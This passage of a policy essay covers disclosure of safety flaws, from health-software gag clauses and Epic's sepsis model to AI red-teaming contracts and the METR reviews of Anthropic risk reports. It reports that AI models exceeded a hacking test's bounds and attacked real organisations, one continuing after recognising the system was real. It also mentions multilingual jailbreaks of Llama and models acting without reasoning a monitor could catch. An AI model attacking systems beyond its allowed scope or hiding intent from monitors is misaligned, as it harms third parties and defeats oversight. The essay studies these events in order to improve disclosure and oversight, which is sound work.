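The committee admitted that there was very little evidence about how often vendors used gag clauses or what effect the clauses had, partly because the contracts were hard to obtain. In a later chapter, *A Shared Responsibility for Improving Health IT Safety*, it nevertheless called the prohibition on exchanging information "the most critical barrier to patient safety and transparency", which was an expert judgement rather than a measurement. There is reason to doubt that judgement, because the same chapter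 reports that most harmful events in medicine go unreported even where hospitals run strong programmes to encourage reports. The committee might therefore have found little evidence even without gag clauses.

It recommended that the US health secretary ensure, as far as possible, that vendors let customers share safety information, including screenshots. It also suggested a public list of vendors whose contracts allowed this. Many of the restrictions were in standard wording that a small practice might sign without noticing, and the list would have helped it choose a vendor that allowed sharing without hiring a lawyer.

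### The dispute over gag clauses

In 2015 the news organisation Politico obtained 11 contracts through public records requests. They covered six of the largest vendors, and Politico found that 10 of the 11 blocked hospitals from revealing problems, according to Healthcare Dive. Politico noted in *Doctors barred from discussing safety glitches in US-funded software* (2015) that taxpayers had put $30 billion into electronic records.

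Eleven contracts are a small sample, and public records requests mostly reach public bodies, so the share among private hospitals could have been different. But the finding covers six big vendors whose standard terms probably applied to many other customers.

Some lawyers disputed Politico's description. RealClearHealth's *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research* (2015) cited attorneys who had negotiated hundreds of these contracts and had never seen a true gag clause, meaning a ban on disparaging the product. Doctors could complain in public as long as they did not break the terms on confidentiality and intellectual property.

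The two accounts differ less than they seem to. David Classen, a doctor who had served on the Institute of Medicine's committee, told Politico that insiders regarded those same confidentiality and intellectual property terms as the biggest barriers to reporting harm, according to MedCity News. So a doctor could call the software terrible, but might break the contract by showing the screen that had caused an overdose, even though the screen is far more useful for safety than the complaint. AMIA, a professional association for people who work on health information systems, described some contracts that went further and made buyers adopt vendor-written policies against disclosing errors, bugs and design flaws.

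Users most often met restrictions on screenshots. In a survey published in 2018, *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*, 63% of respondents said they had no right to publish images of their record system for research. Another 21% said they could do so freely, 7% said they needed special permission, and 9% didn't know. These answers reflect what respondents believed about their contracts. Some may have been mistaken, but a mistaken belief that publication is prohibited also keeps images from being published.

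### The federal ban

Congress addressed the problem in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which set conditions that developers must meet to get their health software certified. One condition concerns what customers may say. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the certification programme. ONC proposed the detailed rule in 2019 and asked the public how common gag clauses were, because nobody had an official count (WBUR, 2019). The final rule, issued in 2020, is aimed at practices, including gag clauses, that would stop users from discussing problems with the software (ONC, 2022).

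*§ 170.403 Communications*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), prohibits a developer from restricting what anyone communicates about six subjects, except in ways that the rule lists. The subjects are the software's usability, its security, its ability to exchange data with other systems, users' experiences with it, how users have used it, and the developer's business practices in exchanging health information.

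How much a developer may restrict depends on who receives the information and why.

| What someone wants to communicate | To whom | What the developer may restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events, hazards and unsafe conditions | Government agencies, accreditation bodies and patient safety organisations | Nothing, even if the information is confidential or proprietary |
| Security threats, unlawful practices or breaches of the certification rules | Government agencies (for breaches, ONC or a certification body) | Nothing |
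| Experience with a released product | Anyone, including the public | Only parts that reveal intellectual property or features users don't see |
| Screenshots and video | Anyone, including the public | Alterations, and more images than the point requires |
| Knowledge gained solely from testing before release | The public | All of it, until release |
| Anything known to the developer's own staff and contractors | The public | All of it |

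The rule handles trade secrets better than a general NDA does. A developer can still protect its source code, because users don't see it. It can also protect its intellectual property, but only as far as necessary, and it can't use copyright to stop fair use of part of a screen. When someone reports a hazard to a safety body, the developer can't restrict the report at all to protect these commercial interests. The public can be told somewhat less than the regulator, which seems a sensible compromise.

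The exception for pre-market testing allows some limits on what beta testers say, but the right to report hazards to a government agency overrides it. A hospital trying out an unfinished product can therefore report a danger to an agency immediately, whatever it signed. None of the AI beta terms compared earlier lets a tester do this.

Once the product is on the market, the developer must stop restricting discussion of the protected subjects. The wording is less clear about a fault that a tester saw only in the beta and the developer fixed before release. The duty to lift restrictions after release is subject to the permitted restrictions, including the one for pre-market testing, so a developer could argue that the old fault stays secret. If the developer abandons a product before release, the restriction would never end, as under Airship's beta terms.

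Because rewriting thousands of existing hospital contracts at once would have been expensive, ONC lets a developer with an offending contract in force on 30 June 2020 wait to remove the clause until the parties next renew or change the contract. In the meantime, the developer may not enforce the clause. It must also write to the affected customers every year, starting in 2021, to tell them so.

The rule applies only to developers in the voluntary certification programme. It does not cover companies that sell hospitals a separate AI tool and have no certified software, or vendors that supply banks, schools and law firms. A hospital may therefore be free to describe the failures of its record system, while an ordinary NDA stops it from describing those of an AI note-taking tool it bought from another company.

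### The rule in 2026

The rule was still in force in August 2026. In October, ONC issued a large deregulatory package that removed 14 of the technical criteria for certification and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The contents of the package, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), list changes to five conditions of certification. The condition on communications isn't one of them, so the ban on gag clauses appears to have survived. Most of the package's changes take effect in late December 2026.

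The package did remove another source of information about AI by ending a requirement for "model cards" for AI tools, as Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. A model card summarizes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it performed in tests. ONC argues that the package as a whole cuts burdens on developers and makes it easier for new ones to compete. But hospitals that get less information from developers will depend more on each other's experience, and the rule on communications only gives them permission to share it.

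### Did hospitals start to share more?

The available evidence on the ban's effect is discouraging. Bapna, Miller and Ratwani measured how many journal articles about the usability and safety of electronic records included screenshots before and after the ban. According to the American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* (2025), the share was 7.6% before the ban and 7.5% after it, while the share of articles that would have benefited from a screenshot nearly doubled.

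The study appeared in 2023, only three years after the rule, and research can take that long to reach a journal. A count of published screenshots would also miss other effects the ban may have had, such as more reports to regulators or more frank conversations between hospitals. Still, if fear of the contracts had been the main thing stopping researchers, some increase in published screenshots would have been likely.

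The American Medical Association blames a lack of awareness, and wants hospital leaders, vendors and journal editors to publicise the change. That fits the 2018 survey, in which many people believed they had no right to publish. Another reason may be that speaking out is riskier here than on Glassdoor, where reviews did change after states weakened NDAs. A journal article names its authors and usually identifies a hospital that must keep working with the vendor, whereas a Glassdoor review is anonymous and takes a few minutes to write.

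### Epic's sepsis model

Independent tests of one hospital algorithm show what customers can learn when researchers publish their results and name the product. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading vendor of electronic records, released a model that uses a patient's record to estimate the risk of sepsis and alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

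Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Outside tests of Epic's first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. These tests included one from 2021 led by Andrew Wong of the University of Michigan.

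Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the poor results. One is that the first version used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection, so the model could score well by predicting what the staff already knew. Another is that Epic tested the model against sepsis labels that weren't based on clinical criteria.

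Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits, of which 7,401 involved sepsis. The new version sent alerts while the old one ran without sending any, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

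Epic's own figures for the new version, from three sites, were 0.83 to 0.86, so on this measure the company had not exaggerated. But the researchers got those figures from a video call with two people at Epic.

A nurse can't tell from an AUC how many alerts will be false. To compare sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis, missing the other 40%.

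| Second version of the model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores to check per case of sepsis within four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

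At these rates, the model caught about 800 of the 1,345 patients with sepsis at Michigan, missed about 540, and flagged about 5,300 patients who didn't have it. The figures for a four-hour window look far worse because the model rescores every patient every 15 minutes and each high score counts separately. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for several hours, as the researchers recommend.

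The last row of the table concerns patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour. The researchers left these patients out because, on Epic's advice, they ignored scores from that hour if there was no blood count yet, as early scores were too erratic. If those patients count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and about 54% at Emory. Whether they should count is debatable, since some arrived so ill that no prediction was needed.

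Results varied so much between sites that a hospital can't rely on another hospital's experience, good or bad. A threshold score of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, but Emory could set its threshold at 37. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to run its own test, and observe that many health systems adopt such tools without doing so. This lack of local testing may explain much of the delay between the model's release in 2018 and the critical studies that followed. There is no evidence that a gag clause caused the delay, and the federal ban was already in place by 2021.

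The weaker version also stayed in use after publication. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still had the first. Switching takes work, and some of those organisations may have found that the old model did well enough on their own patients, while others may never have checked.

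## Hired red-teamers and independent researchers

Red-teamers can find failures in days that a customer might take years to run into. Hired red-teamers often get to test a model before its release, and they sign an NDA in return. Independent researchers sign no NDA and choose their own questions. But they usually have to wait for the release and accept the product's terms of service, which may forbid the tests they want to run.

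### What hired testers agree to

In 2023 OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside testers for its new and existing models. It wanted people from fields such as chemistry, law and child safety, and didn't require experience with AI. Members might work only five or ten hours a year, and OpenAI (2023) offered to pay them for their time on each project. They would work under an NDA, and the company warned that this work might stay confidential indefinitely. They could still publish their own research.

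The company added that it had published many of its red-teaming findings in blog posts and *system cards*, documents that describe a model's tests and risks. It gave no total, so outsiders can't tell whether "many" means most of the findings or a small share. The company also decides how to word each finding, and a tester under an NDA can't publish a different account.

It is reasonable for a company to publish only some of its testers' findings, because some are duplicates or trivial, and the company may fix a serious fault before release. Outsiders would still benefit from knowing about a serious fault that has been fixed, since users may find a new way around the fix.

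OpenAI picks the members for each project and tells them not to expect to work on every one, so a tester left out because OpenAI was unhappy with them would have no way of knowing that was the reason.

### What independent researchers agree to

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI developers. Most of the developers banned jailbreaks and other attempts to get around safety measures. These bans are meant for people who want to misuse a model, but they also cover researchers testing whether misuse is possible. A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or sue the researcher.

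| Developer and system | Researchers' accounts known to have been suspended | Gave users some justification for enforcement | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | None known | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | None known | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
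| Cohere, Command | None known | No | No |

Longpre and colleagues kept most of the suspensions anonymous to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check them. The exception involved an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning and gave no refunds, so he lost hundreds of dollars in fees. For someone who studies AI models full-time, losing an account can also end unrelated projects that depend on it.

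The paper reports that, because of this uncertainty, some of the authors and their colleagues shared findings only with close contacts or published them late. Researchers also had an incentive to test milder problems instead of the most dangerous ones. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who wanted the policies changed, and the authors acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But the evidence could also understate the problem, because everyone in the sample had gone ahead with safety research despite the risk, and anyone the terms had scared off completely was missing.

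Most of the research was on models from OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's models were capable and widely used, and Meta let people download Llama and run it on their own computers, without an account that could be suspended. Counting published flaws would therefore have been a poor way to compare developers at the time. The count partly depended on where researchers felt able to look, so a company that scared them away could have had the fewest published flaws.

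### The safe-harbor proposal

Some developers already had a *safe harbor*, a promise not to penalise people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. These promises mainly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and usually didn't protect a researcher who got a chatbot to produce hate speech or medical misinformation. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so even a careful researcher couldn't rely on the promise.

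Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. One, the *legal safe harbor*, is a promise not to sue over good-faith research into any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids. In the United States, a company might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised computer access, or under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's section on bypassing technical locks. The company would agree to treat the research as authorised and to waive any terms prohibiting it. The company would not be the only judge of good faith, and researchers could defend their conduct in court.

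A company can't waive criminal law, and producing some kinds of images is a crime in certain countries even if the purpose is to test a filter. The paper therefore also asks governments for guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection.

The *technical safe harbor* protects researchers from having their accounts suspended, which a promise not to sue would not prevent. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they granted. The University of Michigan had already served as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a company could run an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers, and restore researchers' accounts if it had wrongly suspended them.

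The obvious objection is that an attacker can claim to be a researcher. This is easier to handle in lawsuits than in decisions about accounts, because a court can review what someone did and deny protection to an attacker who broke the rules. A company that sees an account asking for weapon designs has to decide quickly whether to close it. Longpre and colleagues accept that the difficult part of the technical safe harbor is telling researchers from attackers without much effort. Vetting researchers in advance would help, but it favours people at well-known institutions over people like the artist who was Midjourney's most persistent critic.

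After OpenAI saw an early draft of the paper, it widened its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The authors thought the scope was still unclear. For example, the word "academic" might exclude journalists and artists.

The proposal was about products already on the market. It would not have released a hired tester from an NDA.

### Bounties and contests

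The 2024 comparison is no longer a guide to what any of these companies allows, because they have replaced the models it covered and can change their terms at any time. OpenAI has moved furthest towards paying outsiders for reports. Its security page invites good-faith research and offers rewards for reporting security flaws, and the company has since added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems specific to AI.

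OpenAI's safety programme accepts, among other things, reports that an AI agent took a harmful action, if the harm is plausible and material. It also accepts reports of attacks in which text planted by an outsider takes control of a user's agent, but these attacks must work at least 50% of the time. The threshold spares staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes an attack that works 1% of the time, which could still affect many people if tried on a million users.

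A bounty gives researchers a reason to report a flaw to the developer. The programme's publication rules and what the developer chooses to announce determine whether the public also learns of it. A bounty is therefore only a partial substitute for the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted, which would protect researchers whose findings the company had not asked for and might not want.

OpenAI has also run a public red-teaming contest with a $500,000 prize pool on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Tech Policy Press praised the company for involving the wider community but had reservations about the contest's scope and its instructions for presenting findings. Entrants had to find flaws that nobody had identified before. This requirement is good for discovering new problems, but it makes the contest a poor way to measure how common known flaws are, because people who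 find them again win nothing for reporting them.

### The unpublished government exercise

Findings can also stay hidden when the government organises the tests. In autumn 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards, held a red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), 457 people enrolled in an online round open to any adult living in the United States. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers.

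The organisers chose testers for a second round from the 30 highest scorers. The round took place in person during CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, from 24 to 26 October. Four organisations had applied to have their AI products tested. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* lists the products as Meta's Llama, an avatar generator from Synthesia, a modelling platform from Anote and a security system from Robust Intelligence. It gives the number of researchers as around 40, which may include people other than the selected testers.

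The testers found 139 new ways to get around the products' safeguards. Llama, for example, would give information about joining terrorist groups if the user asked in certain languages. The testers also judged how useful NIST's list of AI risks was for this kind of work, and reportedly found some categories too vague. To publish the results, NIST would therefore have had to include criticism of its own guidance along with the companies' failures.

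The figure of 139 shows that skilled people could find many weaknesses in about two days. It doesn't show how often ordinary users would run into them, or which of the four products was safest, because the number of attempts on each isn't public.

The testers' report was complete, but NIST did not publish it. In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant recalled that this was in January 2025, the month Donald Trump took office, and told readers to draw their own conclusions. Several people familiar with the matter told *Wired*, which broke the story in August 2025, that the report was withheld to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. One participant suspected that the reason was opposition to work on diversity, and another theory was that the government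 had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction.

Most of these accounts are anonymous, and NIST and its parent department declined to comment. Political caution is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation, and none of the reported explanations involves an NDA. While the online round was under way, the participant who wrote the blog post had also mentioned the exercise publicly in *Red Teaming*, adding that it was very easy to get a chatbot to reveal its "secret identity". So people in that round apparently felt free to discuss it, at least in general terms. It isn't known what the in-person testers had signed.

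A year later, the organisers were still withholding details. In their paper, Kennedy and colleagues attribute the in-person round to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although the press had already named NIST. They don't name the four organisations or say how many flaws the testers found. Representatives of the companies had attended the event and could learn from it directly, but developers of similar products and their customers could not.

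NIST's centre for AI standards later helped analyse a red-teaming competition run with Gray Swan, an AI security company, and NIST published some of the lessons. A general policy of secrecy therefore probably does not explain the missing report.

### The Irregular incidents

The company Irregular tests models' hacking skills for AI developers, usually before release. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during its tests. The models were supposed to attack simulated companies, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and one of the invented companies had the same name as a real website.

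Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) dates the incidents to May, but *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the earliest of Anthropic's own incidents to April.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest incidents involving Anthropic's models |
| May | Three incidents involving Google's Gemini |
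| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate incident, in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its own test records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and starts contacting the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its incident |
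| Same week | Meta confirms its incident |
| 7 August | Irregular declines to say whether the fault affected other clients |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents after a report in the *Wall Street Journal* |

Confidentiality does not explain the silence before late July, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had yet noticed its own incidents. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which a model had attacked real systems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that monitoring software works poorly on such tests because the records are full of hacking that the models are supposed to do. Anthropic had already published a system card for Mythos 5, one of the models involved, but the card could not describe failures that nobody had noticed.

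Anthropic began searching for its own failures because OpenAI had publicly disclosed one involving Hugging Face. Within three days of that disclosure, Anthropic had found three incidents that its staff, its testing company and the two victims it managed to reach had all missed. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have looked, and the faulty tests could have continued.

### Why Irregular kept quiet

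Irregular knew by the end of July that the fault had affected several customers. Its spokesperson said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Anthropic gives a slightly different account, saying that it told Irregular about the incidents. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google found out at the end of July.

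On 7 August, after three developers had spoken, a journalist asked Irregular whether any other developers were affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

A week later, Irregular published its account. It said it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented in public, "out of respect for their respective processes", but Google did not comment publicly until five weeks after Irregular's post. Irregular also wrote that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures, which suggests that others had not.

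It is unknown whether a contract required Irregular to wait. In its post, Irregular gives courtesy as the reason and does not mention an NDA. A testing company would normally owe its customers some confidentiality, and it also has commercial reasons to let them speak first, because it depends on a few large developers for work. Irregular may also have worried about lawsuits. Martin asked Irregular and the three developers whether any victims were considering legal action or the police had been in touch, and none of them answered.

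Google did not think its incidents required public disclosure, and it had a reasonable case. Its security team had contacted the affected companies, Irregular had corrected the fault, and the public already knew how the tests had gone wrong. According to Sabin, Gemini had also stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's system.

But Google's silence left outsiders with the wrong count. In late August, *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal, still described breaches by models from "at least three firms". In it, Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, warned that there might be more cases nobody knew about. Google had by then known for weeks about further cases involving its own models. Anyone comparing the big developers that August would have thought better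 of Google than of its rivals, although the main difference was that Google had not disclosed its cases.

The number of victims is still unclear. Anthropic and Google each reported three, and OpenAI and Meta each reported one, for a total of eight. However, Irregular says that models from several customers targeted the same website, so the total probably counts at least one victim more than once.

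### What separate accounts added

The staggered announcements also made the problem look bigger in one respect. Constantin points out that the public heard about a series of breakouts by different models, although much of the trouble came from a single supplier. Four developers independently losing control of their models would be more alarming than one badly configured test. Irregular had told Martin by 7 August that the first three developers' cases were "the exact same" issue, but readers could not know how many more cases there were.

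Irregular's account would have been a poor substitute for the developers' own. Irregular concentrated on one test scenario and argued that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model. Anthropic described three scenarios and important differences in how its models behaved. One model kept attacking after it had recognised that the system was real. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not, and a newer one stopped. Martin noticed that Irregular's assurance that there had been no "sophisticated cyber action" was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of how far one model had gone. Journalists could make that comparison only because both companies had published their accounts.

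A separate incident that summer shows that a testing organisation can report in its own name. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found on 28 July that models it was testing had gone beyond the limits of an exercise. It told OpenAI on 3 August that two of the 19 events involved an OpenAI model. Both had published accounts by the next day, and OpenAI (2026) links to the institute's. Reporting may have been easier for the institute because it doesn't depend on fees from developers the way Irregular does, and it may also have had different terms.

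After the incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers. The review would cover the scope of tests, internet access, monitoring and clearer procedures for notifying people about incidents. With these changes, developers might have learned of the incidents sooner. The company's list does not include a right for testers to tell the public about incidents.

### Does publishing flaws help attackers?

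Developers have a good reason to keep some findings secret. If a red-teamer gets a model to give instructions for a dangerous weapon, a report with the exact prompts would let other people do the same until the developer blocked those prompts. An unedited report could do more harm when the testing is more thorough.

Software security has dealt with a similar problem through *coordinated disclosure*, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes. Longpre and colleagues would make this a condition of their safe harbor, requiring researchers to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The delay protects users while the maker works on a repair, and the deadline prevents the maker from putting off the repair or the publication indefinitely.

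OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers how it reports flaws in other organisations' software to the makers and how it discloses them. But OpenAI warned in the 2023 invitation that its own red-teamers might have to stay silent indefinitely. Red-teamers accept payment and see unreleased products, which may justify a longer wait before disclosure, but a serious flaw in a product that millions of people use shouldn't stay secret just because the person who found it was paid.

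The Irregular disclosures were not especially slow by the 90-day standard. Ninety days from 27 July would have been 25 October, and even Google had confirmed its incidents by then. But the waiting period is meant to allow time for repairs, and Irregular said it had fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. The victims may have needed longer to secure their own systems. Anthropic dealt with this by describing all three incidents without naming the victims. It promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others for the time being to protect the organisations involved. Google could have published a similar summary in August.

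The government exercise failed the same standard more clearly. Ninety days from the end of the in-person round was 24 January 2025. The first detailed press reports came about seven months after that and depended on people who were willing to talk.

This system works less well for AI models than for ordinary software. A programmer can often correct the faulty line of code, but after a developer blocks one jailbreak, a slightly different version may still work. An attack on one company's model may also work on another's, so the company that received the report can't protect everyone. Developers also can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, as with Meta's Llama. For some flaws, 90 days might be too short, and waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing.

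A better approach is to decide separately whether to publish each kind of detail. Attackers gain most from the exact prompts and the steps for repeating an attack. Buyers and regulators mainly need to know what kind of harm the model did, how many attempts the attack took, how serious the result was and whether the developer has fixed the problem. NIST could have published the 139 findings by product and type of harm without including the prompts.

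Even a summary can help attackers. If researchers report that Llama's safeguards are weaker in certain languages, attackers learn where to start, but every other developer also learns which languages to test. Attackers can download Llama and experiment in private without risking an account ban, so secrecy here would probably hinder defenders more than attackers.

When a flaw affects several companies, they also need a common publication date. In its post, Irregular calls for clearer ways to share information between organisations and an agreed framework for releasing transcripts before the next incident. But it let its customers make their announcements separately, so the company least willing to speak determined when the public would have the full count. If Irregular had set one deadline for all four at the end of July, each would have had the same time to warn its victims, and none could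 have looked safer than the others by keeping quiet.

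## Evaluators inside AI companies and the right to publish

An outside evaluator who works inside an AI company handles confidential material every day, so the two sides have to agree beforehand on what the evaluator may publish. METR describes its terms with Anthropic in its published reviews, so outsiders can follow how that arrangement developed. In 2025 METR commented on passages that had been cut from Anthropic's own document, and a year later Anthropic was also cutting passages from a document METR had written.

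Most of these reviews concern Anthropic's *risk reports*, in which the company explains why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's staff can read material that Anthropic leaves out of the public version, so their reviews give the public a second opinion on an argument that readers can't see in full.

### Judging Anthropic's cuts

Anthropic's summer 2025 report was about *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe, such as by hiding a back door in code or spoiling safety research. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to release, and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts.

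METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judges the cuts by four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR accepted the reasons that Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the cuts were a reasonable compromise between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
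- **Materiality:** whether any of the missing information mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

The cuts were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had got. Anthropic said that some details could help people misuse its models and that others were commercially sensitive. METR accepted both reasons and found the cuts justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could trust that the rest of the text was complete.

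Two of the cuts did matter to METR's assessment. Anthropic argued in part that Opus 4 was too unreliable at long, complex tasks to carry out sabotage, and METR thought it important to know how the company had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability from the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had estimated the increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines training computation with improvements in method, but wouldn't publish the estimate. After METR recommended a summary, the public report at least told readers that METR had received one. Anthropic treated the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 in much the same way.

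METR thought it was right to withhold these details. But it wrote that its agreement about Opus 4.1 depended on redacted information, so readers have to trust METR on that point. METR also published its *assurance checklist*, a set of questions meant to confirm the assumptions the safety case depended on, but was unable to publish Anthropic's answers.

METR also disclosed that an earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new, because Anthropic had corrected many of the earlier problems. The corrections improved the report, but someone who saw only the final 12 issues would underestimate how many the outside reviewers had found. The earlier count is therefore useful for the same reason that the total number of pilots is useful to someone comparing products.

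The arrangement didn't prevent METR from criticising Anthropic. The company had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on bad goals "instinctively", without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could catch. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4 and agreed that the overall risk was low. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it again read the full text and used the same four criteria.

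### Evidence that nobody had to redact

A company can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of the document. In May 2026 METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It published that conclusion even though Anthropic had given it private material for the review, so confidential access doesn't always lead to a favorable assessment.

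The report contained no redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. However, METR pointed out that it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic summarised but did not publish, including the company's internal research tests, its monitoring for signs that progress was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used its models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic should have left it out.

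A one-sentence summary of a survey can conceal as much as a redaction, and readers are less likely to notice because nothing marks where the data would have been. This report may therefore be no more open than the one from 2025, even though it has fewer blacked-out passages. METR's four criteria work best when the company has first written everything down and then removed some of it.

### A veto that Anthropic did not use

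On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of another part of an Anthropic risk report. The terms allowed Anthropic to veto the review and to redact any part of it. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic redacted nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions while the company reviewed the text, but made minor changes to the wording and to some of its methods after Anthropic commented.

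This is evidence that a developer can hold a veto without abusing it. It is weaker evidence about vetoes in general, because readers would never see a vetoed review or any statement in it about the veto. If a developer blocked two reviews out of ten, readers would see only the other eight and might think the developer very tolerant. Nothing in METR's statement suggests that Anthropic has ever blocked a review, but outsiders would have little chance of learning about a blocked review unless the evaluator were free to disclose it. Drug companies have held similar vetoes over trials they paid for.

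A veto can also affect what evaluators put in their first draft. METR's assurance covers changes made after it had a draft, and no such statement can show whether an evaluator avoided a subject because the developer might object. Jurkovic and colleagues probably had little to avoid in this case. They called their review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, without the wider access METR was getting for another project. They expected different terms for future work.

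### Access like an employee's

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September stronger independent assessment of the company's models and safety practices. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

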